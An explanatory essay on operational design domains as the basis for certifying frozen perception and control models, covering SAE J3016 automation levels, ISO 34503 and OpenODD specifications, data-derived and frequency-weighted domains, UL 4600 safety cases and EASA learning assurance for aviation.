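# Operational design domains as the basis for certifying frozen perception and control models

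## What is an operational design domain, and why does a frozen model need one?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a developer intends an automated system to work. The term comes from automated driving. An ODD matters most for systems built around a trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. This is because nobody can tell from inspecting such a model what it will do in a setting its makers never tried. An authority therefore approves the system only for a stated domain.

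Suppose a delivery van steers by camera. Its developer trained the model on pictures of streets in daylight, tested it on dry roads and got approval for those conditions. One December afternoon, the van is still out at dusk when it starts to snow. Snow covers the lane markings and the kerb, a parked white car is hard to distinguish from the drift behind it, and the van needs a much longer distance to stop. The van is still working as built and the approval was sound, but the tests behind that approval included no snow or dusk, so neither the developer nor the authority has any evidence about what the van will do next.

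*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's University of York guide for the car industry, traces limits like these to two sources. The first is sensing and perception. A camera, for example, may work poorly when bright sun hits it at a low angle. The second is the vehicle itself, whose stopping distance changes on water or ice. Both kinds of limit affect the van in the snow.

### The definition and the terms around it

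The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known mostly as J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. J3016 defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These may include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that drives only inside a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, however many variables go into it, and all its conditions must hold at the same time, so nightfall alone would put that vehicle outside its ODD.

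SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014, and the current edition is the April 2021 revision. A technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also current, though under review. The first edition used the term "driving modes", which SAE International later dropped as imprecise. The wording has been stable since then, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, uses the same definition, taken from the 2018 edition.

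J3016 also defines terms for what the system does within its ODD and when it leaves it. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, except choosing the destination: steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The fallback is the response to a failure that stops the system from doing its share of that task, or to an ODD exit, when actual conditions stop matching the ODD. Either a person takes over the driving or stops the vehicle, or the system stops it. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that the person or system brings the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, or it may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help.

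Six levels of automation then follow from who does what.

| Level | Driving task | Fallback | ODD limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | None |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, with help in either steering or speed | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; driver supervises | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional | System | A person who stands ready to take over | Yes |
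| 4, high | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full | System | System | None |

From Level 3 upwards, nobody has to watch the road, so the system must keep within its own limits. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor and enforce their ODD and to refuse to operate outside it. A Level 3 system that reaches the edge of its ODD prompts a person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so a Level 4 van should detect the dusk or the snow and park.

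The limits of an ODD allow some leeway. A Level 3 feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines may cross a short stretch of faded ones using a digital map or the car ahead as a guide, and SAE International does not necessarily count that as an ODD exit. The feature asks the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. This is sensible on a motorway, but it requires the system to recognise when a change in conditions has become serious, which it cannot do if it cannot tell snow from pale asphalt.

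Level 5 has no ODD limit. Instead, a Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. In a white-out or on a flooded road it would pull over and wait, so it still needs a fallback. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, point out that "unconditional" operation at Level 5 does not mean operation anywhere on earth. The ISO specification for writing ODDs, *Road Vehicles*, is less precise and describes Level 5 operation as possible everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis count as Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, treats Level 5 as hard to achieve.

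A higher automation level does not mean a more capable vehicle. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed, enclosed courses where they meet few hazards, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a far harder job. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its ODD. The public usually hears only the level, and often hears neither. Kim and colleagues cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

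### What freezing a model secures

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed before approval and do not change afterwards. The benefits are that the version in the field is the one the assessors tested, and that the same input always gives the same output.

Writing about aircraft, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes a model as a function *f* from a space of inputs *X* to a space of outputs, and the ODD as a description of *X*. Once learning stops, *f* stops changing, so its errors become systematic. If the model misreads a picture once, it will misread that picture every time, in every vehicle that carries the same weights. Investigators can therefore replay a recording, reproduce the error and check a repair. Repeatability helps less on the road, where a camera hardly ever delivers exactly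 the same picture twice. Even a slight change of light makes a new input, and repeatability guarantees only that the model would give the same answer, right or wrong, if that exact input recurred.

A frozen model can still give wrong answers. Let *g* be the true function, which gives the required answer for each input and is usually not known in full. The model generalises perfectly if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, but developers train and test on only a sample of *X*, and Pai notes that no one can calculate the error on the remaining inputs exactly. At best, theory can put a probable bound on it. This bound applies only to inputs drawn from *X*. Pictures of snow at dusk lie outside the van's *X*, so the bound does not cover them, but the model still returns an answer in the usual format. For example, a model that labels each patch of an image as road or not-road will also label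 patches that show snowdrifts.

Pai's formula for the probability that a model fails shows where the danger comes in:

P(failure) = Σ **1**(*x*) · Pr(*x*), summed over all inputs *x* in *X*

Here **1**(*x*) is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets *x* right, and Pr(*x*) is how often *x* occurs. Freezing the model fixes **1**(*x*), but Pr(*x*) depends on the environment the model runs in.

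Suppose, with invented figures, that the van's model misreads 1 in 1,000 daylight pictures and 300 in 1,000 pictures of snow at dusk. On a test set with 99% daylight and 1% snowy dusk, it fails on about 0.4% of pictures. In a hard winter week, when half the pictures show snow at dusk, it fails on about 15%. The error rate has risen almost fortyfold, although the model's weights haven't changed. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training and test data and the data it receives in use.

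Such a shift can happen without the vehicle leaving its ODD. If the developer had listed snow and dusk as permitted conditions, the van would have been inside its domain all week and would have failed just as often. A list of permitted conditions does not determine the failure rate, so Pai counts a careful account of how often each input occurs among the key requirements for defining an ODD. In the opening case, the model would be just as weak in snow, but nobody would know its failure rate there because the tests contained no snow.

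### Why regulators prefer a fixed version

The van must not learn from the snow it drives through, because an approval applies to only one version of a system. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization that assurance means evidence of safe and reliable function within the declared operational domain. That evidence includes configuration control, which means knowing exactly which version is in service. If a model learns in use, the evidence no longer applies after the first update. The model may get better at snow and worse at rain, and no one would find out until someone repeated the rain tests. Vans on different routes would also learn different things, so a fleet with one certificate would soon be running many different untested models.

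Aviation's numerical safety limits are another reason to freeze a model. Safety assessments cap the average probability of a harmful event and divide that allowance among the parts of the aircraft. For a braking aid that uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs on the airfield, Pai calculates a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 flights for the learned component. Engineers can test a frozen model against such a limit, but they would have to repeat the test each time the model changed.

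A fixed version cannot adapt to new road signs or new kinds of vehicle, so the manufacturer has to learn about them instead. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulations, summarised in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. A manufacturer can then train a new version, freeze it and test it before release, but the vans already on the road will not get better at driving in snow until then.

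### A design decision and a fact about the world

SAE International leaves the manufacturer to set the ODD, and notes that the choice may reflect business considerations such as revenue as well as technical limits. If a developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough in the conditions first specified, Hawkins advises that further restrictions may be necessary. The developer can add a restriction quickly, for example by excluding night driving.

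The actual operating conditions are whatever the system meets in use, inside the ODD or outside it. Removing a line from the ODD document does not change them, though an operator sometimes can by other means. The airport shuttle stays inside its domain because physical barriers keep other traffic and the weather off its course. On an open road, no one can control the conditions this way, and the most the developer can do is arrange for the vehicle to stop.

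A vehicle can also be unsafe inside its ODD, and this is harder to notice than snow. Suppose the van is driving on a dry road on a clear winter morning, with the sun low and straight ahead. It is inside its ODD, which requires daylight and a dry road, but glare hides most of the scene from the camera. If the people who wrote the ODD never considered the sun's angle, quite possibly nobody tested for it. Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the ODD may be left out of the safety assessment and later appear as unexpected hazards. A developer therefore has to show that the vehicle is safe inside the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. The vehicle has only its own sensors to detect the change, and snow may already have covered them.

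### Beyond the road

Most of this reasoning applies beyond cars, and other industries have adopted it, sometimes under another name. EASA's guidance on machine learning has a section on the operational domain and the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, explains that the operational domain applies to the whole system and the ODD to its machine-learning part. Designers of crewless ships use the term "operational envelope". Mining companies run driverless haul trucks in zones that they close to ordinary traffic, and makers of driverless tractors restrict them to mapped fields. Armed forces approve weapons with autonomous functions for stated uses and settings, under their own rules.

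With weapons, unlike the other cases, an enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which a model fails. An enemy who discovers that a model misreads vehicles under netting at dusk will use netting and wait for dusk. In terms of Pai's sum, the enemy influences how often each input occurs and will favour the inputs that the model gets wrong. Because the model is frozen, a trick that has worked once will probably keep working until someone replaces the model. Can a written boundary still support an approval when an enemy chooses some of the conditions?

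## How is an operational design domain written down?

To write an operational design domain, developers pick attributes that describe the surroundings, such as road type and rainfall, and set the permitted values for each. They then add rules for combinations, since a speed that is safe on a dry road may be too fast in rain. Finally, they decide how to treat anything the document does not mention.

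Not everyone who follows these steps means the same thing by an ODD. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collect definitions that range from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the domain in which it can operate safely. Snow would be part of the delivery van's ODD under the first definition but not the second. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many such misunderstandings to ambiguous terms. The ISO specification *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503) avoids the confusion by adding a second term, target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where someone wants to use the vehicle.

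### Attributes, ranges, combinations and defaults

*Road Vehicles* sorts attributes into three classes: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including junctions, lane markings and the road surface. It also includes traffic lights, although their colour changes, and bridges that open for ships. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are moving objects, including other road users and the vehicle itself.

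Each class divides into finer attributes. Lane markings, for instance, may be clear, blurred, temporary or missing. A developer can stop at any level, but naming a broad attribute includes everything the taxonomy lists beneath it. A developer who writes only "rain" is therefore claiming that the vehicle can drive in a cloudburst. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the developer has to state that limit in the ODD. Similarly, everything inside a named zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer excludes it.

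Part of this ISO taxonomy came from PAS 1883, a specification that the British standards body BSI published in 2020. BSI (2025) has since turned it into a free guide to applying ISO 34503, with more examples and a fuller account of the grammar.

The ISO text requires an objective measurement for every attribute but lets the manufacturer set the limit. A limit may include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. Limits are easier to compare if everyone defines terms like "fog" and "rough surface" the same way, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) published a lexicon, aimed at Level 4 fleets. AVSC also recommends that a developer start with the roads the planned service needs, then describe their fixed features, identify the constraints on using them, and finish with a plain narrative that the public can follow. AVSC argues that the manufacturer has to write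 all this because no outsider could work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it.

If an ODD only sets a separate range for each variable, it allows any combination of permitted values. Additional rules can exclude some combinations. In an ISO example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Rain and a speed of 60 km/h are therefore each inside the ODD, but the two together are outside it.

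OpenODD is a computer-readable language for ODDs, announced as a concept by ASAM (2022), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. One of its main features is a default for conditions the developer doesn't mention. A permissive ODD allows them, and a restrictive ODD excludes them. ASAM gives lane width as an example. A developer who forgets to specify it in a permissive ODD has allowed even 1.5 m lanes, which are probably too narrow for an ordinary car.

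An ODD written in OpenODD must also define every situation as either inside or outside the ODD, so that an engineer can use a program to check whether a recorded trip or a simulated scene falls within it. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, as a structured text file or in a language for simulated test scenarios, and convert between these formats.

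### A delivery van's ODD, written out

The table gives a short restrictive ODD for the van. The rainfall limit is the ISO example, and the other figures are invented.

| Class | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | One mapped district of 12 km² |
| Scenery | Road type | Distributor roads and local roads |
| Scenery | Lanes | At least 2.75 m wide, with clear markings |
| Scenery | Slope | Up to 8% |
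| Environment | Precipitation | Rain below 2.5 mm/h; no snow or hail |
| Environment | Light | At least 1,000 lux |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Environment | Air temperature | 3 to 35 °C |
| Moving objects | Other road users | Motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Moving objects | The van's own speed | Up to 50 km/h when dry, up to 30 km/h in rain |

This ODD rules out the snowy dusk, but several of its entries are vague, including the one for light. The minimum is sensible, since a dull day gives more than 1,000 lux and sunset only a few hundred, but the table does not specify where to measure it. A meter on the roof facing the sky will show far more than one facing a shaded street. The table also makes no allowance for the few seconds when the van will drop below the limit under every railway bridge. And because it sets no maximum, the table allows driving in the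 low winter sun that blinds the camera.

A worse fault in the speed rule is that it depends on whether rain is falling. When a shower ends, the rule allows the van to return to 50 km/h at once, even though the road is as wet as before. Osborne and Hawkins similarly argue that safety may depend on water on the ground or on a lens, however it got there, and that developers may not know which matters until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. A better rule would depend on whether the road surface is wet, which the van would then have to detect.

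The phrase "clear markings" gives no measurable standard for clarity. The familiar word "pedestrians" covers children, people carrying mattresses and people lying in the road, and the developer needs evidence for each of these cases.

The restrictive default also causes problems. The table doesn't list dogs, so the van leaves its ODD whenever a dog crosses the street. A permissive default would avoid this, but it would also declare the van fit to meet dogs, horses and trams that nobody tested it with. The restrictive default is safer for an approval because a forgotten item leads to an unnecessary stop rather than an untested drive, provided that the van recognises the dog. Neither default helps with something missing from the taxonomy. If the taxonomy has no entry for mirrored shopfronts, whose reflections look like a second street on camera, nobody can include or exclude them. ASAM accepts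 that no taxonomy will be exhaustive, and requires an ODD to be complete only relative to the taxonomy it uses.

### From named conditions to model inputs

A person can check most of the table with a map, a thermometer and a light meter, but the van's model receives pictures. Each picture has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes about 6 million numbers. An enormous number of different pictures fit one line of the table, and the table doesn't show which ones the developer has tested. A drop of water on the lens changes every picture, even after the rain has stopped and the conditions listed in the table are back to normal.

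A perception model can also classify two pictures differently when a person would describe them in the same words. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, recalls a well-known picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. AVSC points out that automated systems perceive the conditions in an ODD differently from people, and that these differences vary between developers.

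European aviation bridges this gap with a separate domain for the machine-learning part. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separate domain follows from EASA's broad definition of an ODD. For the braking aid that looks for No Entry signs on an airfield, the domain of the whole system might list airfields, taxiing speeds and visibility, while the domain of its model might list the sign's height in pixels, the viewing angle, and the brightness and blur of the picture.

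Engineers then have to connect the two. They might show that in the worst permitted visibility and at the highest permitted speed, the sign still appears at least 20 pixels tall while there is time to brake. An assessor can check this using optics and stopping distances, without understanding the network. Software can also measure brightness and blur in each picture during operation. But these measurements only summarise a picture, and a picture of a sign half covered in stickers may still have acceptable values for all of them.

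### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in a project. Christensen and colleagues argue that some links between conditions, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to define that early. They propose collecting records of operating conditions first and using them to set the ODD's boundary.

Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Around each point the method places a bell-shaped function, α₁, α₂ and so on, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines these functions into a single score for any condition *x*:

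α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) · (1 − α₂(*x*)) · … · (1 − α_N(*x*))

If two records lie near *x* and contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using records kept out of the construction, so that the boundary should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If some conditions are known to lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the bells that contribute most to their scores until those scores fall below a second, lower limit.

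Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively. They already knew the true ODD, so they could compare the derived one with it on a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points inside the derived ODD were also inside the true one. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, the derived ODD covered only 59% of the true ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records included no data from large areas of it. The 10% figure applies only to conditions that resemble the records.

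The method excluded gaps well. In another test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical part's ODD. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records, wrongly admitted 55% of points from the gap. The new method admitted 4%, and about 0.6% when given examples of points to exclude.

The main weakness for certification is that the boundary shows where records are dense, and a system can be unsafe in conditions it meets often. The derived ODD therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues did not test the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records, and they offer the result as one piece of evidence within a safety case.

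The method also suits some models far better than others. A collision-avoidance model takes in a short list of numbers, which are more or less the operating conditions. The synthetic tests went up to twelve parameters, but with sparse data and only five parameters, the shape of the ODD already depended heavily on one setting. The van's model takes in 6 million pixel values, far more than the researchers tested.

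### Recording how often each condition occurs

An ODD's boundary does not show how often each condition inside it occurs, but the van's failure rate depended on those frequencies. Wiesbrock proposes adding them to the ODD and gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7%.

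The method starts from a taxonomy and adds how often each value, such as heavy rain or a freight line, occurs on its own. Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of these figures. The modeller then describes how the values depend on each other, either with a strict rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or with a curve, such as temperature peaking around midday. An algorithm searches for the joint distribution that preserves every individual frequency and matches these dependencies as closely as possible. Test cases drawn from this distribution occur in realistic proportions, and standard statistical methods give the number of cases needed.

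Wiesbrock built a model of this kind for automatic trains. Each line has three to seven sections, whose length and curvature depend on the type of line. High-speed lines, for example, are usually long and nearly straight. The model adds weather, signals, stations, woods and roads that cross the track, and generates schematic scenes with a train and two cars. In an earlier research project, test cases from a rudimentary version served as prototypes for testing an obstacle detector, but Wiesbrock reports no detector results and leaves a thorough trial on a working AI system for later.

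Realistic proportions give a precise result only if the cases within each class are about equally hard for the model. Wiesbrock would keep splitting classes until this is true, but concedes that developers can hardly do so systematically. A system can also perform well on average while failing one group of people. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million and the detector passes. Wiesbrock would therefore require it to meet the limit for each group separately. The same precaution makes sense for snow, which adds little to a yearly average however badly the van handles it.

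The frequencies must also stay accurate after approval. Weather records are a fair guide to next year's rain, but developers have no comparable data for predicting how often an enemy will use decoys.

### Farms, mines and ships

Unlike a delivery van, a harvester substantially changes the place it works in. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a class of attributes for the work itself. Each entry has a starting state, a trigger and an end state. For example, a crop 70 cm high becomes 20 cm high when it meets the cutter bar. Without such entries, a harvester approved for standing wheat would be outside its ODD once it had cut the crop.

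Felske and colleagues also combine the two defaults. Their farm ODD excludes any attribute it does not mention, but includes everything under an attribute it does mention until someone adds a restriction. "Tractors" therefore means all tractors, whatever their size or colour.

They show the method on a driverless tractor that prepares soil. The first draft allows stubble fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. The developers then invent short scenarios and look for conflicts with the draft. A scenario with a tractor in the foothills of the Austrian Alps leads them to limit slopes to 10%, and one with a walker on a snowy field leads them to exclude snow-covered and frozen ground. After a scenario with dense fog in Denmark, they require at least 50 m of visibility. They also narrow the area from Europe to Germany, because collecting data on all European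 conditions would be too complex. The example is simplified and describes no real product.

The ODD excludes anyone 2 m tall or more, because the hypothetical detector could mistake such a person for a tree. The limit is exact, but nobody measures visitors at the edge of a field, and a tractor that mistakes a tall visitor for a tree cannot detect that it has left its ODD. The restriction writes a known weakness of the model into the conditions of use, which helps justify the approval more than it protects tall visitors.

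Felske and colleagues describe a requirement from the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table for collision-prevention systems in mines. It covers dust, lighting, terrain and machine states such as reversing and starting up, and it uses storyboards to illustrate situations such as a blind approach. The limits depend on the site and change as the site does, so a mine cannot copy another mine's ODD unchanged. An ODD for a crewless ship needs attributes that a road taxonomy does not, such as wave height and current.

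A NATO standard on vehicle mobility replaces some fixed limits with probabilities. It estimates how likely a vehicle is to cross a piece of ground, given the soil, slope and weather, and can label each terrain figure as measured, inferred or notional. Such labels would be useful in any ODD, because a slope limit of 10% offers little protection if the slope on the map is a guess.

### Can anyone specify what a model had to learn?

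Engineers use learned models when they cannot write the rules themselves. For example, nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Requiring a full written specification of where such a model works may therefore seem inconsistent. Wiesbrock accepts much of this objection, considering these systems' environments too complex and diverse to turn readily into ordinary requirements. Osborne and Hawkins think that a complete definition for an open environment could be intractable. *Road Vehicles* also accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet.

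The objection applies to some lines of an ODD more than to others. An ODD has to state conditions, but it does not have to explain how to recognise a pedestrian. Instruments can check many of the conditions without the model, including the zone, temperature and speed in the van's table. Only a person or another learned model can judge whether "pedestrians" and "clear markings" apply. In practice, the meaning of these terms comes from the pictures the developer used in training and testing, so an assessor has to look at those pictures to find out what the developer has promised.

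Osborne and Hawkins suggest starting with a rough description and adding detail only where the safety analysis shows it is needed. For an office robot, the first draft might list only moving objects and fixed ones. The robot must keep a safe distance from both, and the analysts can decide later whether it must also tell a person from a filing cabinet. This approach keeps the document to a manageable length and directs effort to the conditions that matter, but the document will omit any hazard the analysts don't think of.

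General-purpose models are harder still, because people can put them to almost any use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of models such as GPT-3 and Bard are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope, because there are too many applications and each brings its own hazards. Khlaaf proposes an ODD taxonomy for AI systems in general, which would let developers and auditors assess a model for a chosen application under stated conditions.

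Khlaaf's argument depends on distinguishing safety from doing what the designers intended. A system can meet its specification and still hurt someone, so an assessor has to ask what harm it could do in the particular setting its ODD describes.

For a language model, the entries in an operational design domain that someone can check independently would mostly concern its deployment. A hospital might approve a model for summarising discharge letters, in English, for its own doctors, with no access to the prescription system. Access rights and staff accounts can enforce most of that. Requests are harder to limit, because a doctor can type anything, and only a person or another learned model can judge whether a question has moved from summarising a letter to choosing a dose.

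## How does a certificate rest on the domain?

A certificate for a system with an ODD is a conditional claim: this version is acceptably safe while the stated conditions hold. The people who share a street with the delivery van need a broader assurance, because the van can hit them in any weather. A standard rule of probability links the two:

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) · P(inside) + P(harm | outside) · P(outside)

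P(harm) is the probability that someone is harmed on a trip, and the vertical bar means "given that". "Inside" means the whole trip stays within the ODD, and "outside" means the van leaves it at some point. Tests inside the ODD can put an upper limit on P(harm | inside). They provide no evidence about P(harm | outside), and P(outside) depends on the weather, the route and whoever sends the van out.

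Suppose, with invented figures, that the van harms someone on 1 in 100,000 trips inside its ODD. One trip in 100 goes outside the ODD, where the risk is 1 in 100. Overall, the van harms someone on about 11 in 100,000 trips, and ten of those eleven trips go outside the ODD. Making the van ten times safer inside its ODD would reduce the overall rate only to about 10 in 100,000.

An assessor with no evidence about conditions outside the ODD cannot assume that the risk there is 1 in 100. In the worst case, P(harm | outside) is 1, and the total risk is P(outside) plus the small risk inside, or about 1 in 100. The operator can reduce P(outside) by keeping the van in the depot when snow is forecast. The developer can reduce P(harm | outside) by making the van stop safely when a runtime monitor detects that conditions have changed.

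Narrowing the ODD on paper does not reduce the overall probability of harm, P(harm). If the developer deletes rain from the permitted conditions but the van still drives in it, only P(harm | inside) falls, because the wet trips now count as outside.

### Claims, arguments and evidence in UL 4600

To persuade an assessor, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, the car industry's first dedicated standard for fully autonomous vehicles (those that no human driver supervises), covers how to write a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American standards organisation, published it on 1 April 2020.

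One claim in the van's safety case might be that the van stops for pedestrians in daylight and light rain. The evidence might be a log of 3,000 test runs without a failure. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim. For example, the testers may have used the version now on sale and driven in the same mix of streets and weather as the delivery rounds. An assessor can believe every entry in the log and still reject the claim, perhaps because the testers drove only in summer.

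Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the technical drafting, told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Developers may use any sensors and software. Most of the standard's 281 pages consist of requirements followed by "prompt elements", things to consider, graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Developers only have to address those relevant to their vehicle. A prompt about the angle of the sun would have exposed the gap in the van's ODD.

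The prompt lists are not exhaustive. According to the scope statement in ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the catalogue entry for UL 4600, design teams should add whatever is relevant to their vehicle and its ODD. The statement also describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

The scope also affects how a developer can handle an ODD exit. UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle travels from a well-defined initial state to a well-defined end state without human intervention. The van's safety case therefore can't rely on a driver taking over when snow starts, and has to show how the van reaches a safe end state by itself. The safety case must also cover any outside services and infrastructure that safety depends on. If the operator relies on a forecast to keep the van indoors, the safety case must include the forecast, because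 it helps keep P(outside) low. Foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, are also in scope, but UL 4600 leaves most of information security to a separate plan.

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Koopman explains that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, which will not be zero, but the standard leaves the choice of that rate to others. Two developers' vans could differ a hundredfold in risk and both conform, if each developer argued that its own figure was acceptable.

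Checking under ANSI/UL 4600 is also fairly light. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that experts within the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. This assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside firm. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the safety case, and developers do not receive a certificate for conforming. An authority that wants to issue one therefore has to ask for the safety case, judge the evidence and set the limit on risk.

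Koopman expected a new edition every year or two. The catalogue history lists versions dated 15 March 2022 and 17 March 2023, and none since.

### How the ISO standards fit in

UL 4600 is an umbrella for more specialised standards. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But in low winter sun, the van can't see even when its camera and software work as built. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, where a function is inadequate although nothing has failed. Engineers look for triggering events, such as glare, that make the inadequacy dangerous. Rabe (2026) notes that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit support for managing datasets. This is a serious gap for a learned model, because its developer would probably deal with glare by collecting new pictures and retraining.

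ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), it adds risk criteria, validation metrics and monitoring after release. Under the standard, a safety case is proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, so its conclusion again depends on the domain. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using the standard with UL 4600. The van's developer could use ISO 21448 to find the glare problem and ISO/TS 5083 to plan the tests, then use the UL 4600 prompts to look for gaps in the whole argument.

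### The aviation route for frozen models

Aviation sets limits on risk according to how bad the outcome would be. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The airfield braking aid's limit of 2 failures in 10,000 flights comes from such a cap. An earlier safety analysis allowed the sign detector to cause 4 missed alerts in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this because an aircraft meets an average of two No Entry signs per flight.

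Authorities require software to be developed through a process whose rigour rises with the severity of a failure, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones. They don't normally ask for a failure probability. Engineers trace the code to written requirements and measure how much of it the tests exercise. Neither technique helps much with a neural network. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can exercise the entire network, giving 100% coverage. Tests therefore have to be judged by how much of the ODD they cover instead of how much of the code.

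Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. In its guidance, EASA asks for tests on independent data and quantified limits on the model's error. It also restricts early applications to models that learn offline and stay fixed in service.

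Fixing the weights does not guarantee that the aircraft runs exactly the model the engineers tested. Computers round numbers, so adding three of them in a different order can change the last digits, and the onboard computer may use a different order or lower precision. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to limit these differences. Suppose the permitted error is 1.0 and the largest error in the original tests was 0.8. The installed model's output must then stay within 0.2 of the original's on every test input. If it does, the earlier test results still support the installed model.

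This step is the second half of a "W-shaped" life cycle in ED-324, a standard that the European body EUROCAE is writing jointly with SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. In the first V, engineers design, train and verify the model, and in the second they install it and verify that it still behaves the same way. According to the drafting committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue covers only non-adaptive, supervised models up to level C and excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

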